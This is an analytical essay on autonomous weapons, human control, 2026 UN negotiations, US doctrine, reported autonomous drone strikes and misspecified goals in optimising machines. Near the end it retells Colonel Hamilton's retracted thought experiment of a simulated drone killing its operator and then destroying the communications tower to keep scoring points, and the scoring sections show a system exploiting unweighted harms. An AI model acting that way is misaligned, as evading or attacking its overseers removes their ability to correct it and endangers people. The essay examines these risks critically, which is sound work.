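Petrov could at least reason about what the satellites were looking for. With a learned model, a program that works out its own criteria from training examples, the person who approves an attack may not know what the machine is responding to. The neuroscientist Uri Maoz calls this the "intention gap." In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, the Italian edition of his essay, Maoz (2026) argues that it is an illusion to think humans can intervene in a war based on AI, because nobody fully understands how AI works inside. *Measure what the machine does,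 not what it means*, a reply on the online forum LessWrong, credits him with the term and describes the gap as lying between what an AI system calculates and what a human overseer can understand before somebody pulls the trigger.

Imagine engineers train a model on photographs of missile launchers, most of which are under camouflage nets. The model learns to detect nets. It does well in tests because the test launchers are under nets too. In the field, it puts a box around a netted shape and labels it "launcher, 94%." The model has detected a net, which might cover a field kitchen, but the operator thinks she is approving a strike on a launcher. She may see the mistake if the picture is sharp, but if it is blurred or she has four seconds to decide, she has little to go on except the label.

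Maoz's argument assumes that people cannot read a model's criteria, and that approving a choice without knowing its basis is not control. The first assumption is largely true of today's learned models, but not of Aegis doctrine, because a captain can read the rules. The second is less secure, because officers rely on sniffer dogs and other people after seeing how they behave, without inspecting their brains. The LessWrong reply agrees with Maoz that armed forces are pushing poorly understood systems into war, but its title recommends judging machines by their behaviour. Testing could show whether a model identifies launchers by their nets if the test included photographs of launchers without nets.

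This argument is a problem for everyone who relies on human approval. If the operator cannot tell what the model is aiming at, requiring her approval does not solve the problem, and neither do an officer's settings. The most direct remedy is to keep such models out of weapons. The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. It argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain how a weapon functions, for example because it keeps learning after activation, they lack control over its effects, and the weapon may be unlawful by nature.

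### A human decision or a ban

Many opponents of autonomous weapons ask for meaningful human control, which requires people to understand and direct a weapon's use of force, not merely be present. They disagree about what would meet this standard. Ramos would be satisfied if a person made each lethal decision in close ground combat. This view allows a drone to find an enemy soldier, as long as a person looks at the picture and decides whether to shoot.

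Others want states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition of campaign groups, told the UN talks that new rules must "reject the automation of killing" as well as keep meaningful human control. In practice, this position is close to asking only for human control, because a drone that waits for a person's approval is not an autonomous weapon and would stay legal under such a ban. The two sides disagree about a machine that selects and attacks people while a supervisor watches, ready to stop it. Supporters of a ban would reject that machine, while someone who asks only for human control might accept it if the supervision is good enough.

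The ICRC belongs to the second camp. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain, and any that are designed or used, in the words of its proposed text, "to be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons." It gives three main reasons for the second ban. It can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a serious risk of unlawful killing. Police and security forces, which human rights law allows to use force only as a last resort, might adopt them. Armed groups or criminals could also get hold of them.

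For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC asks for limits similar to those Boulanin and colleagues proposed in 2020. It would allow attacks only on objects that are military objectives by nature, and only where no civilians are present. A person would have to supervise and be able to step in. The ICRC cites anti-personnel landmines as a precedent, because many states first restricted them and then banned them when the restrictions proved inadequate. That precedent is limited because the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. A closer parallel may be the treaty on blinding lasers, which states agreed before anyone had used those weapons widely.

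### The text of the UN talks

States negotiate about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the December 2025 version, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control." To ensure this, states should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. They should also ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.

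These measures are close to control set in advance, and they do not require a person to approve each attack. The chair had asked states, among other things, whether people can exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and attacks a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter that follows the talks.

In September 2026 the same disagreement came up in a debate over how to define autonomous weapons. Under the draft, a weapon would not count as autonomous if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. A new proposal would have required them to determine "the moment of engagement" as well. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel objected that people have already made the critical judgment once they have determined the target. China feared that the addition would bring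 many weapons it regards as non-autonomous under the definition. Armed forces have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, it said, and no operator can know in advance when one will go off.

Three days later, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that people have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon counts as autonomous if people give it only a class of targets and it identifies which objects belong to that class. On this reading, the definition covers a drone that searches for launchers across a valley, but not the skeets that an operator drops over a chosen group of vehicles.

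Negotiators also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment." According to the United Nations record, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to put "human" before both terms and to keep two safeguards that matter for an officer's settings: the assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

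The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, records Austria's later complaint that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been dropped. The summer draft already lacked two provisions that the ICRC considered essential, a ban on weapons that target people and a restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. Turkey stated for the record that the words about control and human judgment do not require constant direct human control. The text therefore supports officers who rely on settings more than critics who want a person to judge every attack.

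### The votes of 2026

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Nine countries abstained, including China. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the same committee approved a resolution a year earlier by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly then adopted that resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had voted against in the full Assembly, according to United Nations records. Support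 for the resolutions has stayed high, but the United States, whose weapons would matter most to any treaty, has begun voting against them.

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so campaigners looked to the convention's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that it start negotiations on binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the proposal failed at the conference, where any single country can block an agreement. The United States had suggested a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument.

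The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Over two years the experts will "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. For now, commanders who send out an autonomous weapon must obey the existing law of armed conflict, but no new treaty requires a person to judge each attack.

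### Missiles, mines and nominal approval

Those who defend setting controls in advance reply that armed forces have long used weapons that strike well after the decision to attack. A cruise missile may fly for an hour after an officer orders the launch, and a bus may stop beside the target in the meantime. A naval mine may lie in place for months before it explodes. They argue that if these weapons are lawful, the law cannot require a person to decide at the moment of impact.

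Cruise missiles and mines support different conclusions. The officer who launches a cruise missile has picked the target and can consider what is likely to happen around it during the next hour. With a mine, nobody picks the individual target, which is why the ICRC classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. On land, where civilians also walk, the harm mines did led most countries to ban the anti-personnel kind. That record counts against leaving the choice of target to a machine there. The longer a weapon searches and the more targets it can choose from, the less launching it resembles firing a missile at a known building.

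Another reply is that a person's approval may be only a formality. Küsters and Conradie, in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, argue that armed forces can satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement on paper while automation bias, opaque systems and operators' incentives undermine it. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people who have to keep up with machines will bundle decisions, defer to recommendations or change the system's parameters without permission. A commentary in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system work worse. Some experiments on operators support the concern that approval may be only a formality.

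Critics can answer that hurried approval is a reason to give people more time and better information, or not to use the weapon. But in some cases requiring a person to approve every shot could be very dangerous. If two missiles came at the destroyer together, the crew could lose their ship. The ICRC accepts that ships may defend themselves automatically against missiles while a person supervises, without approving each shot, but it would ban autonomous weapons that target people.

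## The case for letting machines act without a human decision

Supporters of greater autonomy in weapons think the reasoning behind automatic missile defence on ships applies much more widely, including to drones that search for targets over land. If a person responds too late, or the drone has no communications link to an operator, people can also die because of the delay.

### Speed, jamming and numbers

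The argument from speed is most convincing in air defence. The destroyer's crew, firing manually, had time to stop one missile but not two. Training the crew to shoot faster helps only up to a point, because the attacker can send more missiles. On land the deadline is often less strict. If a drone finds a missile launcher and nobody approves the strike in time, the launcher may drive away, but that leads to deaths only if it later fires. So the argument is stronger for weapons that stop an attack already under way than for weapons that search for targets.

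Jamming creates a different problem, because a person can approve an attack only if the drone can send a picture and receive an answer. In Ukraine, drones kept losing the signal and missing their targets. The Institute for the Study of War reports in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that both armies have pursued machine vision as a remedy since at least mid-2023. It lets a drone store an image of its target and follow the target after the link drops. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate of small piloted drones from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. An army that needs ten hits would then have to launch about 14 drones instead of 50 to 100.

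These figures support automating the flight to the target, but not the choice of target. Citing a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, The Decoder adds that people still made every decision to attack. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes a combat test near Kharkiv in which Ukraine's new interceptor drones guided themselves despite electronic warfare. But according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's account in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), an operator picks the incoming drone and orders the attack.

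A jammed machine has to choose its own target only when nobody could pick one before the link failed, for example because the target was moving or hidden far behind the front. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, but the cable limits their range.

Part of the case is that there may be too few operators to check every target. Suppose an officer launches 300 drones and each finds a target within ten minutes. Operators would then receive an average of 30 requests a minute for approval to strike. If checking a picture takes 30 seconds, the officer needs 15 operators working without pause. Each drone also needs a working video link. With only five operators, either most requests go unanswered or each picture gets ten seconds.

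Operators are also in danger. RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* describes a Russian unit, Rubicon, that reportedly hunts Ukrainian drone crews. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told the outlet he wanted operators to be able to fly drones from any city in the country at first, and the drones to be autonomous eventually. Moving operators farther away would protect them and keep the decision with a human, but a longer control link would give the enemy more opportunities for jamming.

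### Enemies who may not wait

Some officials argue that their side cannot keep a rule the enemy ignores. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026) cited a Financial Times report that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that people always choose the targets. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO countries were debating similar changes. The report also quotes a senior American special operations officer, who urged troops to be careful that AI delivers violence only where they intend.

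The British official may be right about the enemy, but skipping human approval gives an enemy an advantage only where approval takes too long. That advantage could matter a great deal when drones fight drones. It matters much less in a strike on a parked vehicle, where an enemy who doesn't check will hit more of the wrong vehicles.

Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister for six months until the summer of 2026, went further, telling the New York Times that autonomous weapons are "the new nuclear weapons", in razomua.media's translation, and that countries that have them will be protected. But few countries can build nuclear weapons, whereas the computers that investigators found in some Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars each. If almost every army can afford autonomous weapons, owning them may protect a country less than Fedorov hopes.

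### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Another argument is that machines could make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, so it can wait until it is surer of its target. His evidence is mostly about people, such as a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted hitting civilians or damaging their property without need. The survey is good evidence that soldiers mistreat civilians, but it doesn't show that a machine would do better in the same situation. Although a machine wouldn't panic, it might not recognise that a driver speeding towards a checkpoint was frightened.

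Other experts compare autonomous weapons with unguided bombs and shells, which cannot check what they are about to hit. Kramer (2026), the New York Times bureau chief in Kyiv, reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that some of these experts therefore want future rules to require AI in weapons. The comparison is fair if the army would otherwise have fired an unguided shell, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to replace a pilot who is watching the target on video. Researchers would need to test soldiers and machines on the same scenes, including some that the machine's designers had not prepared for, and there is little evidence of this kind.

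### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US military has begun to plan for the situation these arguments describe. In April 2026 it approved a revision of its targeting doctrine, its official procedures for deciding what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed it, and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, republished their article.

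A new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, in which a person initiates each action, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," an arrangement known as a human on the loop. The chapter goes further and warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines.

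When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply and the revision seem to contradict each other, but they can be read as consistent.

The simplest explanation is that the official was describing the present, while the chapter describes a possible future. An armed force can keep people in the loop today and still plan to remove them from it later.

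The official's wording also leaves room for machines to choose targets, because he did not define "critical operational decisions." If the critical decision is to activate a weapon with certain settings, a person is in the loop even when the weapon then picks its own targets. This illustrates Chapa's remark that everything depends on where we draw the loop. An appendix to the doctrine allows the same reading. It makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area whatever automated tools they use, and an officer can decide all of these before launch.

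The claim that the Pentagon's AI does not select targets is hard to reconcile with weapons already in service, such as Aegis, which can fire by itself on its Auto-Special setting. The claim can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes older systems that follow written rules. It also does not bind the Pentagon, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop.

### NSPM-11 and the ordered update

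The rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No update appeared to be public as of early December.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. Much of the memorandum supports this reading, including an instruction to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. But it also requires every AI system the armed forces adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The last two terms matter for an officer's settings because the memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as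 the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it as needed.

Settings can help an officer steer a weapon, but they don't make it controllable in this sense. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone in flight if it has no radio link. Such a drone would fail if the requirement applied to each flight. It might pass if staff only had to study one attack and change the settings before the next. The updated directive could specify which reading applies.

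Monitoring also requires someone to do it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage and not all of them weapons. Still, if a doctrine relies on human monitoring, officials should know whether their projects will be monitored.

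Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the order a week after Trump signed it. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, he warned that a rushed update could weaken the reviews that ensure weapons stay within a set area, can be stopped by people and are protected against manipulation (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He feared attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. He also warned that allies might close their bases and airspace to US forces after an accident, which would give an adversary a reason to cause one by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon.

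Gallego asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He wanted replies by 26 June. The Pentagon had not yet written the directive, so he could not show that it would remove any safeguard. But his concern about friendly fire has a precedent, because the Patriot system attacked friendly forces in 2003.

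### Suppliers that set their own limits

The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

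These terms bear on a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic supplies AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the armed forces used them in operations against Iran. According to NDTV, the dispute began because Anthropic insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons." The company also insisted that people should make the final decision to use force.

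The memorandum does not name Anthropic or explicitly forbid suppliers from saying what their products are unfit for. It does forbid arrangements that let a supplier switch off its product when a customer ignores such a warning. There is a good reason for this, because an officer whose weapon stops working when a company objects has lost control to someone outside the chain of command. But a model's maker may know its weaknesses better than any commander. If the maker cannot restrict the model's use, that knowledge protects people only if the officer receives it and acts on it, for example by limiting the weapon to targets that the model recognises reliably.

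### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The argument from numbers is shaping how the US military organises itself. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' separate drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a timetable of 30 November under which the Pentagon is to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and the command should begin work by 1 October.

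Vincent writes that a new command of this kind must be authorised in law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), thinks the president can create it under existing law, although Congress may have to act to give the command its planned powers over budgets and purchasing.

The mission statement calls for "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and for imposing higher costs on the enemy than its own forces bear. Unmanned weapons need not be autonomous, since a pilot can fly a drone remotely. But if the command buys cheap drones faster than the services can train pilots, commanders will have a strong incentive to let the drones choose targets themselves.

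### Drones without an operator link

Several reports from 2026 describe drones that have already chosen their own targets without a link to an operator, though independent confirmation is limited.

The oldest of these attacks became public on 10 June, when New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a Ukrainian test from about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker with a commercial interest in the technology. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." In August,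 Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the test as unconfirmed. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack.

There is more evidence for a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small Molniya drone flying towards a gas station hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian officers and investigators told Kramer that operators had sent the drone to the gas station but left it to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. They found a small Nvidia computer on the drone but no antenna. The computer was unencrypted, they said, so they could see stored images of the terrain and code for the kinds of objects the drone would attack.

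Almost all of this comes from the Ukrainian side. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Outlook India found no public Russian confirmation. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone, but a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without choosing a target. The claim that the drone chose its own target therefore depends on the code, which the investigators examined.

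Even if they are right, US policy might class the drone as semi-autonomous, because the tanks at one gas station could count as a specific group of targets that its operators had selected. The attack is also poor evidence about how well machines choose targets, because the drone hit a wall before it reached any tank.

Other reports suggest these were not isolated experiments. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysis of another Russian drone, the V2U, which had no parts for operator control and appeared to select targets independently. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Fedorov said Ukraine had tested a drone with no radio link in strikes on occupied Crimea. He gave no dates and said the drone was not in mass production.

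### When only the settings are left

If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the officers who launched the ten quadcopters specified little more than a target area. The drones were to destroy whatever they found there, so the only protection for a medic or a villager who had stayed behind would have been where the officers drew the boundary. The officers had to be right that only enemy soldiers were inside.

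The operators in Zaporizhzhia apparently chose much more: a route, a destination and a type of object. More precise settings would not have made the attack acceptable, because the destination was a gas station in a city. Local air defence officials believe Russia was deliberately testing its drones on civilian objects. Settings can only make a weapon follow an officer's intention, whether or not that intention is lawful.

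Losing the radio link makes every setting matter more for officers who do want to spare civilians. Suppose a drone is to search a valley for an hour, and the enemy jams its radio after ten minutes. Ten minutes later, a patrol reports that refugees are entering the valley. The officer can no longer call off the attack, so the refugees' safety depends on choices the officer made before launch, such as a shorter flight, a smaller area or a ban on strikes near groups of people.

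The officer also has to decide in advance what the drone should do if it loses contact. The enemy can use a jammer to defeat a drone that returns to base, or to end human supervision of one that carries on. The drone could instead attack only targets that a person approved before the link failed, but then it can't attack a launcher that appears later. An officer who tells it to carry on needs settings that will still be right for whatever enters the valley in the remaining 50 minutes.

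## Whether priorities and limits make the machine do what the officer means

Fox News reported that Bruce Jette, then in charge of acquisition for the US Army, wondered how to properly tell a machine "what I want it to do and what is acceptable and what isn't." When officers set controls in advance, they use priorities to specify what they want the machine to do and limits to specify what is acceptable.

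A computer trades priorities off against each other, so a large enough gain on one can make up for a loss on another. But it discards any plan that breaks a limit, however well the plan would have scored. Aegis doctrine consists mostly of yes-or-no conditions, so a captain can work out on paper what the ship will do with each contact. The captain would find it much harder to predict what a machine will do if it searches thousands of possible plans for the one with the highest score.

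### Three plans for stopping a convoy

Suppose a group of drones is hunting a convoy of three missile launchers on a valley road. The drones' computer gives each plan 10 points for every launcher it would destroy and subtracts 1 point for every munition it would use. The officer chose these invented numbers to make the drones destroy launchers without wasting munitions. The computer finds three plans, each of which would destroy the whole convoy:

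- *Bridge:* wait until all three launchers are on a bridge and bring it down with two munitions. The bridge also carries the pipe that supplies a nearby town with water.
- *Grain store:* strike where the launchers bunch together at a tight bend, which takes four munitions. The fire would spread to the town's grain store beside the road.
- *Open road:* strike where the launchers are far apart and nothing else is near. Each launcher takes two munitions, so the plan uses six.

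The table compares the scores under four versions of the settings.

| Plan | Original score | 5 points off for the bridge | 5 points off for the bridge or the grain store | No strikes near either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 28 | 23 | 23 | Discarded |
| Grain store | 26 | 26 | 21 | Discarded |
| Open road | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Plan chosen | Bridge | Grain store | Open road | Open road |

Under the original settings, the drones destroy the bridge and cut off the town's water. The water pipe has no effect on the score because nobody gave it a weight. But the scoring still leads to the damage, because the plan scores well by bringing down the bridge. A computer that searches for plans that score well will tend to find others like it.

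If the officer notices this in a rehearsal and subtracts 5 points for hitting the bridge, the computer switches to the grain store. After a second correction it chooses the open road, but only by one point. If the convoy has a fourth launcher, the computer chooses the bridge again, because that plan still needs two munitions and scores 40 − 2 − 5 = 33, while the open-road plan needs eight and scores 32. With *n* launchers, destroying the bridge saves 2*n* − 2 munitions, so the penalty has to be larger than that. The officer would have to know how many launchers are in the convoy to choose the right penalty.

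A huge penalty, such as 1,000 points, would solve this problem if the computer could predict with certainty which plans would damage the bridge. In practice it would have to estimate probabilities. If the open-road plan carried a 3% chance that a stray munition would hit the bridge, the plan would lose 30 points and end up at −6, so the drones would score better by doing nothing.

A hard limit is more reliable here. If the officer forbids the drones to aim within 300 metres of the bridge or the grain store, the computer discards both plans, whether the convoy has three launchers or thirty. But like a ban on strikes near refugees, the limit also stops the drones from attacking a launcher inside that distance that is about to fire at a city.

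The limit also applies only to where the drones aim. The computer can check that, but it can only estimate where the munitions will land, so the distance has to include a safety margin. The scoring makes this margin more important, because if the launchers are still close together 310 metres from the bridge, the permitted plan with the best score is to strike them there.

The limit also protects only what somebody thought of. For example, the wrecks on the open road might block the only route to a hospital. An officer can reduce this risk by listing the places where the drones may strike instead, so that anything the officer forgets is off limits. The drones will then pass up some targets that the officer would have been willing to attack.

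A human subordinate would need fewer instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the instructions people give an AI system with contracts, which are usually, and perhaps unavoidably, incomplete. People can still work together under incomplete contracts because they use things outside the contract to interpret it. A lieutenant ordered to destroy the convoy would probably ask before cutting off a town's water, even if the orders did not mention the water. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that could fill gaps in a similar way, which the drones' scoring rule does not do.

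### What happens when a goal leaves something out

The convoy example depends on numbers chosen to make the point, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about machines with incomplete goals.

In their model, a person values *L* features of the world, but the machine's goal includes only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. In the valley, the person might value destroyed launchers, saved munitions and the town's water, while the goal includes only the first two. The person is better off if any feature increases and the others stay the same. But resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can increase one feature only by reducing another.

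Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine improves its score until it settles into a final state, every feature missing from its goal must then be at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the machine could still raise its score by reducing that feature and using the freed resources to increase a feature the goal includes, so the state would not be final.

That may be harmless if the lowest possible level isn't very bad. The main theorem therefore also requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person, and that at least one feature missing from the goal can fall low enough. If both conditions hold, a machine that keeps optimising will eventually push the person's welfare below any given level. This is true whichever features the person put in the goal and however the machine optimises.

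The decline does not have to begin at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only the first two in the goal. The total value of all four rises, levels off and then falls.

Their explanation uses sensitivity, their term for roughly how much the person gains when the machine puts a little more of its resources into a feature. A feature that already has plenty of resources usually has low sensitivity, while one that the machine has depleted has high sensitivity. A machine with a fixed goal keeps adding to the first kind at the expense of the second.

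One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the machine to leave everything outside the goal unchanged. Any improvement in the score is then a real improvement, because nothing else has changed. A list of places where drones may strike is a crude version of this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that the full version is hard to build, because the machine would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

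The other remedy is to let the person check the state of the world at regular intervals, then keep the goal, replace it or switch the machine off. These checks guarantee nothing by themselves, because in the worst case the machine ruins something valuable for a tiny gain before the first check, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

Revising the goal becomes useful if the machine also meets two conditions. It must not waste resources, so it reduces a feature outside the goal only when that raises the score. It must also change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The person can then give the machine a goal made of the features that currently have the highest sensitivity. Raising the score will improve the world for a while, and before that stops being true, the person reassesses and chooses a new goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this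 process can reach the best possible state when it combines both remedies.

Revising the settings between strikes helps because the officer does not have to foresee everything at the start. An officer who sees smoke near the grain store after the first strike can add the grain store to the settings before the second. But the officer must be able to see the valley and send new instructions, and can do neither if the drone is jammed.

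### Short missions

The theorem's most important assumption is that the machine keeps optimising without end, and a drone strike does not meet it. Drones with a dozen munitions and an hour of battery life, for example, can do only so much damage, and they might stop while the officer is still better off than before. The theorem gives no way to tell where the turning point is. One concern in the conference's meta-review of the paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020), was whether the results apply to real settings.

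Weapons differ from the model in ways that do not always make them safer. In the model the world changes gradually, but in the valley the first two munitions bring down the bridge. This weakens the second remedy more than it weakens the warning, because an officer who revises the goal between strikes can't undo the first strike.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents with a limited budget and a fixed number of steps, a situation closer to a short mission. When the budget is gone, the agent's run ends and nothing that happens afterwards counts for it, but the person who gave it the task may still face the consequences. In one example, an AI assistant expects a dissatisfied user to stop talking to it. That would end the assistant's run, but a disruptive answer could go on harming the user for a long time.

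The time left in a flight also affects which targets a drone attacks, because it can't score points after the flight ends. Suppose a drone using the scoring rule from the convoy example has one munition left and detects a vehicle with a 30% chance of being a launcher. An attack is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 points on average. Early in the flight, the drone may do better to wait for a vehicle with a 90% chance, which would be worth 8 points. In the last minute, it is unlikely to find one, and attacking for 2 points is better than keeping the munition for 0. So the drone becomes more likely to attack doubtful targets as its battery runs down, although the officer's tolerance for mistakes hasn't changed.

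The officer could prevent this with a limit that forbids any attack below, say, 90% confidence at any point in the flight, but that helps only if the drone's confidence figures are accurate. The theorem's gradual decline towards disaster therefore doesn't describe a one-hour mission well, but such a short mission creates a different problem.

### The drone that attacked its operator

The events in the best-known story about a weapon pursuing the wrong goal did not happen. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023.

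The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that Hamilton described a simulation in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for destroying them, but a human operator made the final decision on whether to strike. Sometimes the operator refused, which denied the drone points, so it killed the operator. The team then trained it to lose points for killing the operator, and it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using to stop it.

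After the story spread, Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke." He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run such a simulation. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible and said nobody would need to run the experiment to realise that. He is an experienced test officer, but his story is not evidence of how likely such behaviour is.

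It does illustrate the weakness of penalties. A penalty for killing the operator shifts the attack to the tower, just as a penalty for the bridge shifts the drones to the grain store. Before the correction, The War Zone's reporter asked why anyone would program a drone to lose points for attacking its own side when a geofence, a boundary the drone cannot cross or fire into, could prevent the attack.

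The story also makes sense only if Hamilton's drone could fire without the operator's approval, which would be a strange design. If it had needed approval, it could not have attacked the operator, and destroying the tower would have ended its chances to score. The designers of this imaginary weapon treated the operator's refusal as an obstacle to a high score when it should have been a limit on what the drone could do.

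### Golden Horde

In December 2020, the US Air Force tested weapons that followed an officer's settings. The programme, Golden Horde, was meant to let bombs communicate in flight and divide targets among themselves. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021) describes the first drop.

An F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs, a type of guided glide bomb. The bombs established communication with each other, and their sensors detected a GPS jammer. A mission planner had loaded a set of constraints beforehand, which the laboratory calls rules of engagement. The bombs' software used these constraints to determine that the jammer was not the most important target and to identify the two most important ones.

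The commands to steer towards the two targets never reached the navigation system because the weapon software had been loaded improperly. Both bombs hit a "failsafe target location" instead. The laboratory dates the flight to 15 December, but *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (McRell, 2021), an article from the squadron that flew the F-16s, dates it to 13 December.

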